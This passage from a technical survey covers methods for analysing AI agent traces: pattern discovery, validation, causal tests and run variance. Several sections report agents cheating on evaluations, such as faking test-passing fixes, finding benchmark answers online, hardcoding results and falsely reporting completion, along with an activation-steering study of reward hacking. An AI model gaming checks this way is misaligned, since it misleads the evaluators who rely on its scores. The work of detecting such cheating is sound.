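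To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Conversations generated from a list of categories are probably easier to sort than real ones, and the test covered topics, not behaviour. Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, a kind of coordinated misuse that a single conversation may not reveal.

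An agent's behaviour often depends on the order of its steps, so a one-line description of the topic is of little use. Newer methods for agent traces describe runs in more detail. For example, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a judge to describe each run in six respects, including how the agent planned, how it checked its work and what caused any failure, and then groups the descriptions. In one setting, this showed that about three quarters of runs checked only the format of the answer, which a question about the task alone would not have revealed.

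*Transect* (2026) is for very long runs. It divides a run into phases and can separately classify the work of sub-agents, to which the main agent delegates parts of the task. How much it can recover depends on what the original log recorded.

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates grounded theory, a social science method that derives categories from the material. The system labels passages, relates the labels to each other and builds an overall account from them, continuing until new material stops producing new categories (saturation). On six collections of traces, it recovered 73% to 91% of the types of failure that people had identified, and proposed others that they had not listed. This recovery rate is encouraging, but the system still missed up to about a quarter of the known types. The additional types also need checking,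 because they could be real failures that people overlooked or mistakes by the system.

### Fifteen patterns in computer-use runs

In one of the largest examples, *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) analysed 2,981 runs in which Gemini 3 Flash operated ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Of these, 701 passed and 2,280 failed.

A language model first summarised each run without a list of categories and without being told whether the run had passed. The researchers shuffled the summaries into batches that mixed different software, and a model looked for recurring behaviour in each batch. The model had to describe the behaviour without naming any software or buttons, so that the same pattern could apply to a spreadsheet and a medical records system. After merging overlapping patterns, the researchers had 15. A model then marked which of the 15 patterns were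 present in each summary.

They report two measures. The presence rate is the share of runs in which a pattern occurs at least once. The step fraction is the share of a run's steps that show the pattern, averaged over runs. If an agent retries a failed action five times in a run of 10 steps and five times in another of 100, the presence rate is 100% and the step fraction is the average of 50% and 5%, or 27.5%.

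| Pattern | Measure | Failed runs | Passed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying actions that had no effect | Step fraction | 78% | 39% |
| Blocked access, such as a failed login | Step fraction | 23% | 4% |
| Switching to other tools | Presence rate | 38% | 19% |
| Checking its own work | Presence rate | 70% | 91% |
| Saving or exporting the result | Presence rate | 33% | 52% |

Both the presence rate and the step fraction can mislead. Longer runs have more opportunities to show a pattern at least once, so a pattern's presence rate can be high just because the runs are long. The step fraction adjusts for length but makes a single important action look negligible. If a booking agent cancels the wrong reservation in one step of a 100-step run, the mistake has a step fraction of 1%.

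In what Aggarwal and colleagues call tool pivoting, the agent gives up on the software's graphical interface and switches to a command line or another program. Their percentages imply that the agent did this in about 1,000 runs, and that about 13% of those runs passed, compared with about 29% of the others. But the agent may switch tools because the task is already going badly, so these figures don't show that switching causes failure.

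The scoring could also create such a difference, because a run automatically fails if the agent bypasses the intended software. But this probably explains little of the difference, since the checks for bypassing and similar shortcuts flagged only 21 high-scoring runs out of roughly 3,000.

The absolute figures depend on the summaries. A summary divides a run into phases, so the step fractions probably reflect labels for whole phases more than a close reading of every step. If a summary leaves out a brief check, the final stage can't recover it. In the published method, people checked a sample of the pass and fail decisions but not the pattern labels. The comparison between failed and passed runs seems more reliable than the claim that agents spent 78% of their steps retrying, unless the summaries describe the two groups differently.

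### Shortcuts behind good scores

Evaluators have used the same methods to check whether agents got their scores by cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a rubric that lists the known shortcuts for each benchmark and adds an "other" category for unexpected ones. Three language models read each trace and rate their confidence in every shortcut they report from 1 to 10. CAISI's published counts include cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

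CAISI looked for two kinds of shortcut: finding information about the solution that the agent shouldn't have, and satisfying the automatic grader without doing the intended task. Successful cases were rare on most benchmarks. On 498 software tasks, CAISI found that o4-mini passed five by making changes that satisfied the tests but would not have worked as real repairs, and that o3 passed two after reading a later version of the code. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. For example, every model tried to guess the answer to at least one of 40 cybersecurity tasks, and none succeeded.

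A score is therefore a poor measure of how often an agent tries to take shortcuts, because failed attempts don't change it. Even the successful cases would have changed o4-mini's score by only about one percentage point. They still matter because, as NIST (2025) points out, loopholes can penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions. People confirmed each successful case, but CAISI warns that its judges may have missed others. The number of runs also varied between models and benchmarks, so the counts can't be used to rank models fairly.

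CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests starting rubric development with judges that report too much. An early rubric might flag every internet search, for example, and people can then read the flagged cases and narrow the definition. Removing false alarms is easier than noticing a type of behaviour that the judges never report. The judges also became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solutions and examples of what not to flag.

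*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports using Docent to analyse 1,634 traces from three benchmarks. In eight runs, agents had found the benchmark's answers online. In others, they wrote plausible results directly into their code so that it would pass the tests. The analysis also revealed differences between runs that scored zero. An agent that declines to answer gets the same score as one that exposes a customer's credit card details, and some agents had booked flights with the wrong card.

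Some problems came from the tests themselves. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, though the obstacle may not always have caused the failure. On τ-bench, the researchers discovered that one harness gave the agent examples from the benchmark's own tasks. They had already paid for the runs, but left them out of the results.

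The researchers manually checked a sample of the traces that Docent had flagged, which measures precision, the share of reported cases that are real. To measure recall, the share of real cases that Docent reports, people would also have to read traces it did not flag.

Traces also contain only what agents did. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), they can reveal that an agent reached answers that should have been hidden. But the answers might be accessible even if no agent looked for them.

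### What the groups depend on

Careful analysts can get different patterns from the same runs if they make different choices, such as whether to give the first model the outcome. Aggarwal and colleagues withheld it to avoid biasing the model towards expected failures. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* gives its judge information about the scoring and the intended solution, and CAISI found that judges without the score had difficulty determining whether a run had succeeded. It may be best to withhold the outcome when asking what an agent did and provide it when asking whether the agent took a shortcut.

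The choice of judge model matters too, as *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) reports. The paper uses one judge for all the models it examines, so that differences between them can't come from a change of judge. But a single judge can still misread some models more often than others.

The analyst also chooses how finely to divide the runs. *Learning from the Test* (2026) shows the effect of this choice, using reinforcement-learning agents in simulated environments. Its method starts with every run in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until it reaches a set threshold. The number of patterns fell steadily as the threshold rose, but a simulated walking robot still had hundreds at the highest threshold tested.

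For the booking agent, a coarse grouping might have one category for "cancellation errors", while a finer one separates cancelling too early from cancelling the wrong reservation. The coarse grouping is valid, but it combines two errors that need different repairs.

One can test stability by repeating the discovery with different batches, another wording of the question or another model, and comparing the results. A simple measure is the Rand index, the share of pairs of runs that both groupings put together or both keep apart. Suppose the first grouping of six runs is {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and the second moves run 3 into its own group. The groupings differ on two of the 15 pairs, so the index is 13/15, or about 0.87.

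The Rand index greatly overstates agreement when there are many small groups, because most pairs of runs are in different groups under any such grouping. If two methods randomly divided 1,000 runs into 50 equal groups, they would still agree on about 96% of pairs. The adjusted Rand index corrects for chance agreement, much as Cohen's kappa does for labels. Even a high adjusted value shows only that the groups are repeatable.

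### Behaviour that forms no group

A rare behaviour may not form a group. In an example from *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026), a system decided whether to grant access requests, and k-means divided 98 of its answers into five groups. Two groups contained 58 and 37 answers, and the other three contained one each. The paper treated those three answers as negligible, which may have been reasonable in a demonstration, but in a real access system one unusual approval could be the most important case.

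Other clustering methods leave unusual items unassigned. *Divergent Paths* (2026), which groups the individual steps of runs, puts all such steps into one additional category. This keeps them in the data but gives unrelated steps the same label.

Saturation can miss rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in one run in 500, a random sample of 100 runs has an 82% chance of containing no examples. The categories could stop changing long before the first example appears.

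It therefore makes sense to read the leftovers separately instead of discarding them. An "other" category with a written explanation can reveal cases the rubric doesn't cover. Dubois and colleagues also suggest searching first for a broader, more common event. For example, to find booking agents that charge the wrong card, a researcher could have a judge flag every payment and then read those steps closely. This works only if someone already suspects payments are a problem.

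### Confirming a pattern on new runs

Once a pattern has a name and a rubric, the analyst needs to test it on runs that weren't used to find it, because it may reflect a coincidence in the original runs. Suppose we compare failed and passed runs on 15 patterns, none of which is related to the outcome. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

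With nearly 3,000 runs, the difference between 38% and 19% in Gym-Anything is far too large to be due to chance. But Gym-Anything counted the patterns in the same runs, and even the same summaries, from which it had derived them. All the runs also came from one model. The figures describe those runs, but we can't assume that the patterns would be as common with other software or another agent.

The best time to set runs aside is before anyone reads them. How to split them depends on the claim being tested. If the airline wants a pattern that holds for new tasks, all runs of a given task should go on the same side of the split. Otherwise both sides might contain runs of one badly written task, and a pattern peculiar to that task would appear to be confirmed. Testing a claim about other agents requires runs by other agents.

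The analyst then freezes the rubric, the judge and the unit of counting, and applies them to the new runs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) also calls for people to review the rubric's results on held-out runs like these. Dubois and colleagues recommend that the reviewers don't see the judge's decisions or know what result the researcher expects. They should read cases the judge rejected as well as cases it accepted. If their corrections lead to a new rubric, it needs to be tested on another set of unused runs.

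Suppose the airline finds early cancellation in 20 of its first 500 runs, and a judge with the same rubric finds it in 18 of 500 runs on other routes. The behaviour is probably not limited to the first set of tasks. If the judge instead finds it in only two of those runs, and human readers agree that it missed nothing, the airline should look again at the original 20. They may all come from one route where flights often sell out.

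## Testing whether a pattern causes an outcome

Suppose the airline confirms on new runs that its booking agent sometimes cancels too early, and that these runs fail more often. The early cancellations may cause the failures, but both may be more common on routes where seats are scarce. The airline can't tell which explanation is right from the failure rates alone, because it needs to know how the same runs would have gone without the early cancellation.

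The study by Chaduvula and colleagues is a useful worked example, because it includes enough figures to check how much rubric labels can show.

### Rubric labels and failed runs

Chaduvula and colleagues began with a task that suits the older explanation methods, SHAP and LIME. They trained classifiers to sort online job postings into IT and non-IT jobs, then used both methods to explain the predictions. "Software" pushed predictions towards IT, "accounting" pushed them away, and "development" had almost no effect. They then altered the postings slightly and compared the rankings of important words, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation was 0.86 for a logistic regression on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network. These figures measure how stable the rankings are, and a method could give the same wrong ranking every time.

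For agents, they collected one o4-mini run on each of 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. They also collected one run of GPT-4.1 operating a browser on each of 33 tasks from AssistantBench, where agents look up information on the web. The GPT-5 judge marked whether each run violated any of six rubrics.

Let f = 1 if a run violates a given rubric and y = 1 if the run succeeds. The paper compares failed with successful runs, and runs that have a violation with runs that don't:

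violation ratio = P(f = 1 | y = 0) / P(f = 1 | y = 1)

success ratio = P(y = 1 | f = 1) / P(y = 1 | f = 0)

The airline results were as follows:

| Rubric | Violated in failed runs | Violated in successful runs | Violation ratio | Success with violation | Success without | Success ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent tracking of the state | 53% | 19% | 2.72 | 37.5% | 73.5% | 0.51 |
| Actions match the user's intent | 63% | 42% | 1.51 | 52% | 72% | 0.72 |
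| Adherence to a plan | 21% | 13% | 1.63 | 50% | 64% | 0.78 |
| Awareness of and recovery from errors | 68% | 68% | 0.99 | 62% | 63% | 0.99 |
| Choice of tool | 26% | 29% | 0.91 | 64% | 61% | 1.05 |
| Valid tool calls | 32% | 45% | 0.70 | 70% | 57% | 1.24 |

The state-tracking rubric stands out. An agent violates this rubric if, for example, it keeps treating a cancelled reservation as active. According to the abstract, such violations reduce the probability of success by 49%. That is the relative fall, from 73.5% to 37.5%, while the absolute fall is 36 percentage points. "Reduces" also implies a causal effect, although Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly supports correlational conclusions.

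### Recalculating the result

All the airline proportions fit 19 failed and 31 successful runs, with state-tracking violations in 10 of the failed runs and 6 of the successful ones. But another table in the same paper gives 22 failures and 28 successes, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The p-values here were recalculated from the published proportions, not taken from the paper. If violations were unrelated to the outcome, a split at least as unlikely as 10 of 19 and 6 of 31 would occur about 2.7% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p ≈ 0.027). This would pass the usual 5% threshold if state tracking were the only rubric. With six rubrics, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to about 0.83% (5% divided by six), and the result doesn't pass. None of the other five rubrics passes even the uncorrected 5% threshold.

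The disagreement between the tables could matter more than the choice of threshold. If three of the 31 successful runs were really failures, p could range from about 0.0005 to 0.13, depending on how many of the three had a violation.

The AssistantBench results are weaker still, because only two of the 33 runs succeeded. The paper gives the accuracy as 17.39%, although 2 of 33 is about 6%; the benchmark may award partial credit. The judge found a poor choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failed runs and in neither success, so the violation ratio is infinite. Chaduvula and colleagues call such violations "hard blockers". But if the 15 violations had been distributed at random among the 33 runs, there would have been a 29% chance that neither success had one. The ratio for plan adherence is also infinite, but only one run had a violation.

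They also contrast slow failures on the airline tasks, where errors in state tracking accumulate, with fast failures on AssistantBench, where one bad choice ends the run. Each label covers a whole run, so it doesn't indicate when anything happened. The two sets of runs also differ in model, harness and task, any of which could explain the contrast.

In another experiment, the researchers reduced each airline run to its six labels, trained a logistic regression to predict success from them, and calculated SHAP values. The mean absolute values were 0.473 for intent, 0.422 for state tracking, 0.415 for valid tool calls and at most 0.122 for the other three. The ranking ignores the direction of an effect, so valid tool calls rank third even though violations of that rubric accompanied success.

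The ranking also depends on how common each violation is. For a linear model with a yes-or-no feature,

mean absolute SHAP value = |β| × 2p(1 − p),

where β is the feature's coefficient and p is the share of runs with a violation. The second factor is greatest when half the runs have one. The agent violated the intent rubric in 25 of 50 runs and the state-tracking rubric in 16. If the researchers averaged over all 50 runs, the coefficients are about 0.95 and 0.97. So intent ranks first only because its violations were more common.

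Much of the paper's argument holds despite these problems. A ranking of rubrics describes what a second model uses to predict outcomes, and it can't show the airline where a particular run went wrong. A judge that points to a contradiction in the trace at least gives a person something to check. State tracking is also a sensible hypothesis to test next. But the evidence doesn't support the broader claim that attribution methods can't diagnose agents' failures, because the researchers applied SHAP only to the labels, not to the agent's own inputs or steps.

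### The Minimal Explanation Packet

Chaduvula and colleagues propose that every explanation should come with its evidence and with some sign of how reliable it is. They call this bundle a Minimal Explanation Packet. For the booking run with the misread date, it might contain:

- **Explanation:** The agent cancelled the old reservation because it believed a seat was free on 17 May.
- **Evidence and context:** The customer's request, the search result showing 18 May, and the agent's note giving 17 May.
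- **Verification:** In resampled continuations, 10% succeeded with the misreading and 80% without it.

The packet can also describe a whole model. For the job classifier, it could contain the overall word rankings, the postings they are based on and the stability score.

The format is useful because it keeps a plausible explanation together with its evidence, but it doesn't set a minimum standard for verification. The paper suggests rubric labels and replays for agents, but its results include only the labels. A packet verified by another model's reading of the same trace is much weaker than one verified by changing something and running the agent again. The study also didn't test whether the packets help people find or repair faults.

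### Difficulty, length and completion

Suppose that state-tracking violations had no effect on success. Hard tasks could still make them look harmful, as in this constructed example of 200 booking runs:

| Runs | Success with a violation | Success without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 runs on easy tasks | 8 of 10 (80%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| 100 runs on hard tasks | 18 of 60 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
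| All runs | 26 of 70 (37%) | 84 of 130 (65%) |

Within each group, violations make no difference. Combining the groups produces a gap of 28 percentage points, because hard tasks cause more violations and more failures. Statisticians call this confounding. The airline study can't rule it out because it had only one run per task.

Run length can similarly mislead, because difficult tasks take longer and may also fail more often. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs by two coding agents were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, and suggested that stopping long runs early could save computation. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that web agents' success at exploring generally declines as the shortest possible solution gets longer.

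Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, tested the connection between run length and failure with 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. Mehtiyev and Assunção then compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. In this comparison, successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks, and averaged 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed runs.

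Neither comparison measures the effect of taking more steps, because the first compares one agent's runs across easy and hard tasks, and the second compares weak and strong agents on the same task. A stronger agent might take more steps because it tests its work. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent on each task, so they couldn't hold both the agent and the task constant.

As with presence rates, run length also affects the labels themselves.

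A third problem is that some patterns only show that the agent got near the end of the task. In Gym-Anything, agents saved or exported their work more often in successful runs, but an agent that gets stuck halfway has nothing to save. Booking runs that end with a confirmation message usually succeed, but making the agent send that message earlier wouldn't make more bookings succeed.

Knowing the outcome may also bias the judge's labels. Chaduvula and colleagues withheld the outcomes from their judge, GPT-5, but it read complete traces, and the last few steps often reveal whether a run succeeded. A judge that sees a failed booking may look harder for an earlier inconsistency. One could test this by having the judge label traces cut off before the outcome becomes apparent.

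### Comparing runs of the same task

Researchers can run the same agent on each task many times and compare its successful and failed runs within each task. This holds the task's difficulty and the agent's general ability constant.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can change a result. They studied programs that predict from the early part of a run whether it will fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

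In one example, an agent attempts two tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor ignores what happens in each run and assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the first task and 0.9 to every attempt at the second. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. The predictor ranks 81 pairs correctly and one incorrectly, and the other 18 are ties between attempts at the same task, which count as half. Its AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although it can't distinguish any two attempts at the same task.

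In general,

A_pooled = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross,

where A_within compares runs by the same model on the same task, A_cross compares all other pairs, and w is the share of pairs in the first group. In the data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, w was at most 0.07%, so the pooled figure contains almost no information about individual runs.

They tested this on 80,036 runs of the harness SWE-agent with three Llama models:

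| Information used by the predictor | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within the same task and model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate for the task and model, nothing from the run itself | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Behaviour became more informative later in these runs. Across 67,074 runs of another coding agent, AUROC within tasks stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 for the first 20 turns. The predictors used fairly crude features, such as message length, repetition and words that suggest an error, so a detailed rubric might do better.

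The problem also occurs outside coding. On a successor to τ-bench that covers four customer-service domains, a score based only on each model's failure rate on each task could reach a pooled AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98. A rubric that mostly detects difficult bookings could therefore appear to explain failure very well.

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, used repeated runs to make a causal claim. In a benchmark called Toolathlon, 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. In 515 combinations of model and task, the three runs included both successes and failures. For each task, Lee defined a standard set of tools C, containing every tool that more than half of the successful runs used. If T is the set of tools in a particular run, its adherence to the standard set is

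|T ∩ C| / |T ∪ C|,

the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in either. The standard set excluded successful runs by models from the same family, so that a model's own habits couldn't define it. Across 488 combinations with enough data, adherence averaged 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed ones (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077).

Lee argues that the difference is causal because the randomness in a model's sampling is independent of which choices would succeed. This rules out task difficulty and the model's general ability as explanations. But sampling changes many things in a run at once. If the agent happens to misread a date, it might use an unusual tool and also fail, even if the tool didn't cause the failure. Adherence is therefore not randomly assigned in the way a treatment is in an experiment.

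Whether a run finishes could also explain the difference in adherence. Lee found no detectable difference during the first half of the runs. It appeared 75% of the way through and was clearest at the end. Lee interprets this as gradual drift, and reports that one non-standard call raised the probability that the next would also be non-standard by 22.7 percentage points. But if the standard tools for a booking are lookup, search, cancel and book, a run that gets stuck after the search has an adherence of 2/4, while a completed run has 4/4. The gap would then appear late as a result of getting stuck. Lee's checks included run length, which may remove some of this effect, but a stuck run can also be long.

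Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence at the 75% point would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points. Actually restarting randomly chosen low-adherence runs would be a stronger test. That test would need a different rule for when to intervene, because nobody knows when an unfinished run is 75% complete.

### Changing the environment

Experiments can avoid many of these problems by changing one thing and leaving the rest alone. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces ABxLab, a tool for such experiments that intercepts a web page and alters it before the agent sees it.

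In their main experiment, an agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put one product in a shopping cart. There were 50 pairs of products and ten short messages, such as "This product is a best seller!". Each message appeared on the first product, on the second or on neither, which made 50 × 10 × 3 = 1,500 trials per model. The researchers randomized the order of the products. They repeated the experiment with pairs that had equal ratings, then again with those pairs after setting their prices equal too. They tested 17 models in over 80,000 trials.

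The table shows how many percentage points each factor added to the agent's probability of choosing a product. Effects marked "ns" were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Message | Message, equal ratings and prices | Seen first, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 20 (ns) | 37 | 56 | −24 |
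| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 76 | 13 | 53 | −5 (ns) |
| o3 | 78 | 15 | 83 | 8 | 48 | −4 (ns) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 30 | 93 | 1 (ns) | 10 | −13 (ns) |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3 (ns) | −1 (ns) | 1 (ns) | 1 (ns) | 0 (ns) | 93 |
| People | 5 (ns) | 9 (ns) | – | 10 | – | – |

GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always chose the product it saw first. Most other models responded strongly to ratings. When the ratings were equal, many relied on price. When ratings and prices were both equal, the messages had more influence.

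The evidence is strongest for the messages and the order, because the researchers controlled both. Ratings and prices in the ordinary pairs came from the shop's catalogue, so a cheaper product might also have differed in other ways. The researchers checked this for price by making the prices equal. The products that had originally been cheaper then no longer had a significant advantage with any model, which suggests that the models had responded to the price itself.

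The human figures come from 30 people who each made 50 choices, and only the effect of the messages was statistically significant. People used a simpler interface than the agents did, which may explain part of the difference between them. The study covers only one shop, with two products at a time and text without images. The models now have several successors, so the exact effects are probably out of date.

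An agent can respond strongly to a message without making a mistake. If two products have the same price and rating, choosing the best seller may be reasonable, and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" changes what the customer gets for the money. Buecheler and colleagues make the same point about their own experiments, in which they measure a message's influence as a price. They raise the price of the product with the message until the agent chooses it only half the time. If that happens at $11.50 when the alternative costs $10, the message is worth $1.50 to the seller. *CAVEAT* (2026) keeps the best choice for the user fixed while changing the incentives built into the website, so a change that leads the agent away from that choice clearly harms the user.

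All these experiments measure how the environment affects an agent's behaviour. The airline has a further question, which is how the behaviour affects the outcome. It can't directly order the agent to track the state correctly in half the runs, but it can give the agent a helpful display. Suppose the harness shows the current reservation before every action in a random half of the runs. State-tracking violations fall from 32% to 10%, and success rises from 62% to 75%. We then know that the display helped. If it helped only by preventing violations, the gain per prevented violation is

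(0.75 − 0.62) / (0.32 − 0.10) ≈ 0.59,

or about 59 extra successes for every 100 violations prevented. The condition is demanding, since the display might also save the agent a few tool calls. Resampling from the step where the violation occurred would test the link more directly, but only for the runs chosen.

### Model, harness or setting?

After an experiment confirms a cause, the airline still has to decide what to repair. If its agent usually books the first flight in the list, that behaviour could come from the model, a harness that shows only a few results at a time, or a setting where the first flight is usually the cheapest.

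In *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026) propose a general rule that if a pattern persists when researchers change the prompts, roles, objectives and constraints, it probably comes from the model's architecture or what it has learned. Otherwise, it probably comes from those conditions. They warn that a prompt or output filter may hide a problem in the model without removing it.

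The framework is conceptual and reports no experiments. Its categories don't fully match the division between model and harness, because it lists the context window among the model's foundations but places context length, retrieval and tools among the surrounding conditions. A pattern can also persist because nobody changed what produces it.

In the study by Mehtiyev and Assunção, Claude 3 Opus in SWE-agent started editing code immediately on every task, while Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands waited until about step 9.5. Both patterns held across simple and complex tasks, so the individual task probably didn't cause them. But the two agents differ in both model and harness, so the results don't show whether the model or the harness caused the difference.

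It is better to change the model and the harness separately. Within the SWE-agent harness, switching between six models changed the share of tasks solved by up to 51.5 percentage points. Keeping the model and switching the harness changed it by 19.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the model is the main influence and that the harness matters less as models improve.

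This conclusion depends on which models and harnesses the researchers compared. The models in SWE-agent solved between 15.1% and 66.6% of tasks, so a large difference between them was inevitable. They also measured how often two agents had the same outcome on a task. The lowest agreement between two models in SWE-agent was 47%, but agents that solve 15.1% and 66.6% of tasks can agree on at most 48.5%. Such low agreement mostly reflects the gap in ability and adds little evidence about behaviour.

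Agents with similar success rates can also work differently. With the same model, SWE-agent wrote more scripts to reproduce errors and OpenHands ran more searches, though the total number of checking actions was similar. This fits the earlier finding by Ma and colleagues that changing the harness greatly altered the mix of actions. The harness may therefore affect some behaviours much more than others.

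Sometimes the model and its setting jointly cause an outcome. In the shopping experiments, telling the agent that the user doesn't trust expert recommendations nearly eliminated their influence, while saying that the user values them highly made the agent follow them almost every time. Because the influence changes with the instructions, we would attribute it to the setting under the rule proposed by Zhang and colleagues. But the models responded very differently even when the harness and the shop were identical, so the influence also depends on how each model responds to a given instruction.

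For the airline, a practical test would combine two models with two harnesses and shuffle the order of the flights in every run. If one model chose the first flight 80% of the time in both harnesses and the other chose it 30% of the time in both, the model would be the obvious thing to investigate. If the rate were 80% in only one of the four combinations, replacing either the model or the harness might solve the problem. In a position paper, Cherep and colleagues suggest also checking whether a tendency appears in a different kind of task, such as whether an agent that avoids risks when shopping also avoids them when investing.

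### Evidence from inside the model

Different errors can leave the same trace. When a booking agent writes down the wrong date, the model may never have encoded the right one, or it may have encoded it and then lost it. Examining the model's internals could in principle distinguish these cases, which might need different repairs.

Researchers can also intervene on the internals. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) describes an experiment on agents that exploit flaws in how their work is scored. The method estimates a direction in the model's activations that separates such exploitation from ordinary behaviour. While the agent writes, it changes the activations according to

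a ← a − αd,

where a is the activation, d is the direction and α sets the strength of the change. It then compares the agent's runs with and without the change, looking for actions such as choosing an easy grader or falsely reporting that the work is complete. It also compares task success, which is important because damaging the model's general abilities could reduce exploitation too. Another useful control would be to subtract a random direction of the same size.

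Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, used this kind of intervention to vary representations of emotion. This systematically changed how agents behaved over several steps, but strengthening an emotion didn't always produce a stronger effect in the same direction. The results are causal evidence that the representations can influence an agent, but they don't show that the representations explain what it does when nobody changes them. The earlier finding by Okcu and colleagues that editing activations gave only limited control over an agent's action is another reason not to expect too much control from a single activation direction.

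Reading activations without changing them is easier, but it has the same problem with difficult tasks as reading traces. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed coding runs by two open models and extracted the activations after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from these activations whether the run would fail. Early in a run, the probes only weakly distinguished successful from failed runs of the same task. For one of the models, the study could not reliably have detected an AUROC below about 0.55, so it may have missed a small signal. A more complex classifier might also find information that a linear one misses. But if the agent hasn't yet made the error that will cause the failure, its early activations may not contain any information that predicts it.

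## Estimating how often a behaviour occurs

The airline found early cancellation in 20 of its first 500 runs, or 4%. This rate applies to one version of the model in one harness, and it depends on the mix of tasks. If the agent cancels too early in 10% of requests to change a flight and 1% of other requests, the overall rate would be 4% in a test where a third of the requests are flight changes, and 6.4% at an airline where 60% are.

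The 500 runs could also be 500 different bookings, or 50 bookings that the agent attempted ten times each. The airline might be making a claim about those particular bookings or about bookings in general, and the same runs can be enough for the first claim but far too few for the second.

### How much repeated runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten rounds differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. A developer who ran the benchmark once before and once after changing an agent could therefore see a 3-point improvement by chance.

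Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests still changed the models' output slightly. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences led to different solutions. Temperature also affected the average success rate. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of one and 20.4% at zero, so any description of an agent should include its temperature.

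According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the same study calculated that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine rounds, and a 1-point gain about 36. A standard formula for comparing two averages gives similar numbers:

rounds per agent ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between rounds, δ is the gain, and the constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the gain. With σ at 1.5 points, the formula gives 8.8 rounds of 500 runs each for a gain of 2 points, and 35.3 rounds for a gain of 1 point. Halving the gain quadruples the number of rounds needed.

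A model's score on a single task can vary greatly between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run of an expense reimbursement task and 0.10 in another. Another model, Doubao, performed consistently poorly, scoring 0.10 in all three of its runs.

### The chance that every run succeeds

An airline may care less about the average than about whether the agent can handle the same request every time. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the chance that k runs of a task all succeed. If the agent has attempted each task n times and succeeded c times, the estimate is

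pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. For a booking that succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, pass^3 is 56/120, or about 0.47. Cubing the success rate would give 0.51, which is slightly too high on average because the 0.8 is itself an uncertain estimate.

The same formula works for unwanted behaviour if we count its absence as success. If the agent cancelled too early in one of ten runs of a booking, the estimated chance of five runs with no early cancellation is 126/252, or 50%.

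A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. In its own harness, DeepSWE-preview had an average success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had been equally difficult, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The model therefore succeeded much more reliably on some tasks than on others, as GPT-4o did on τ-bench.

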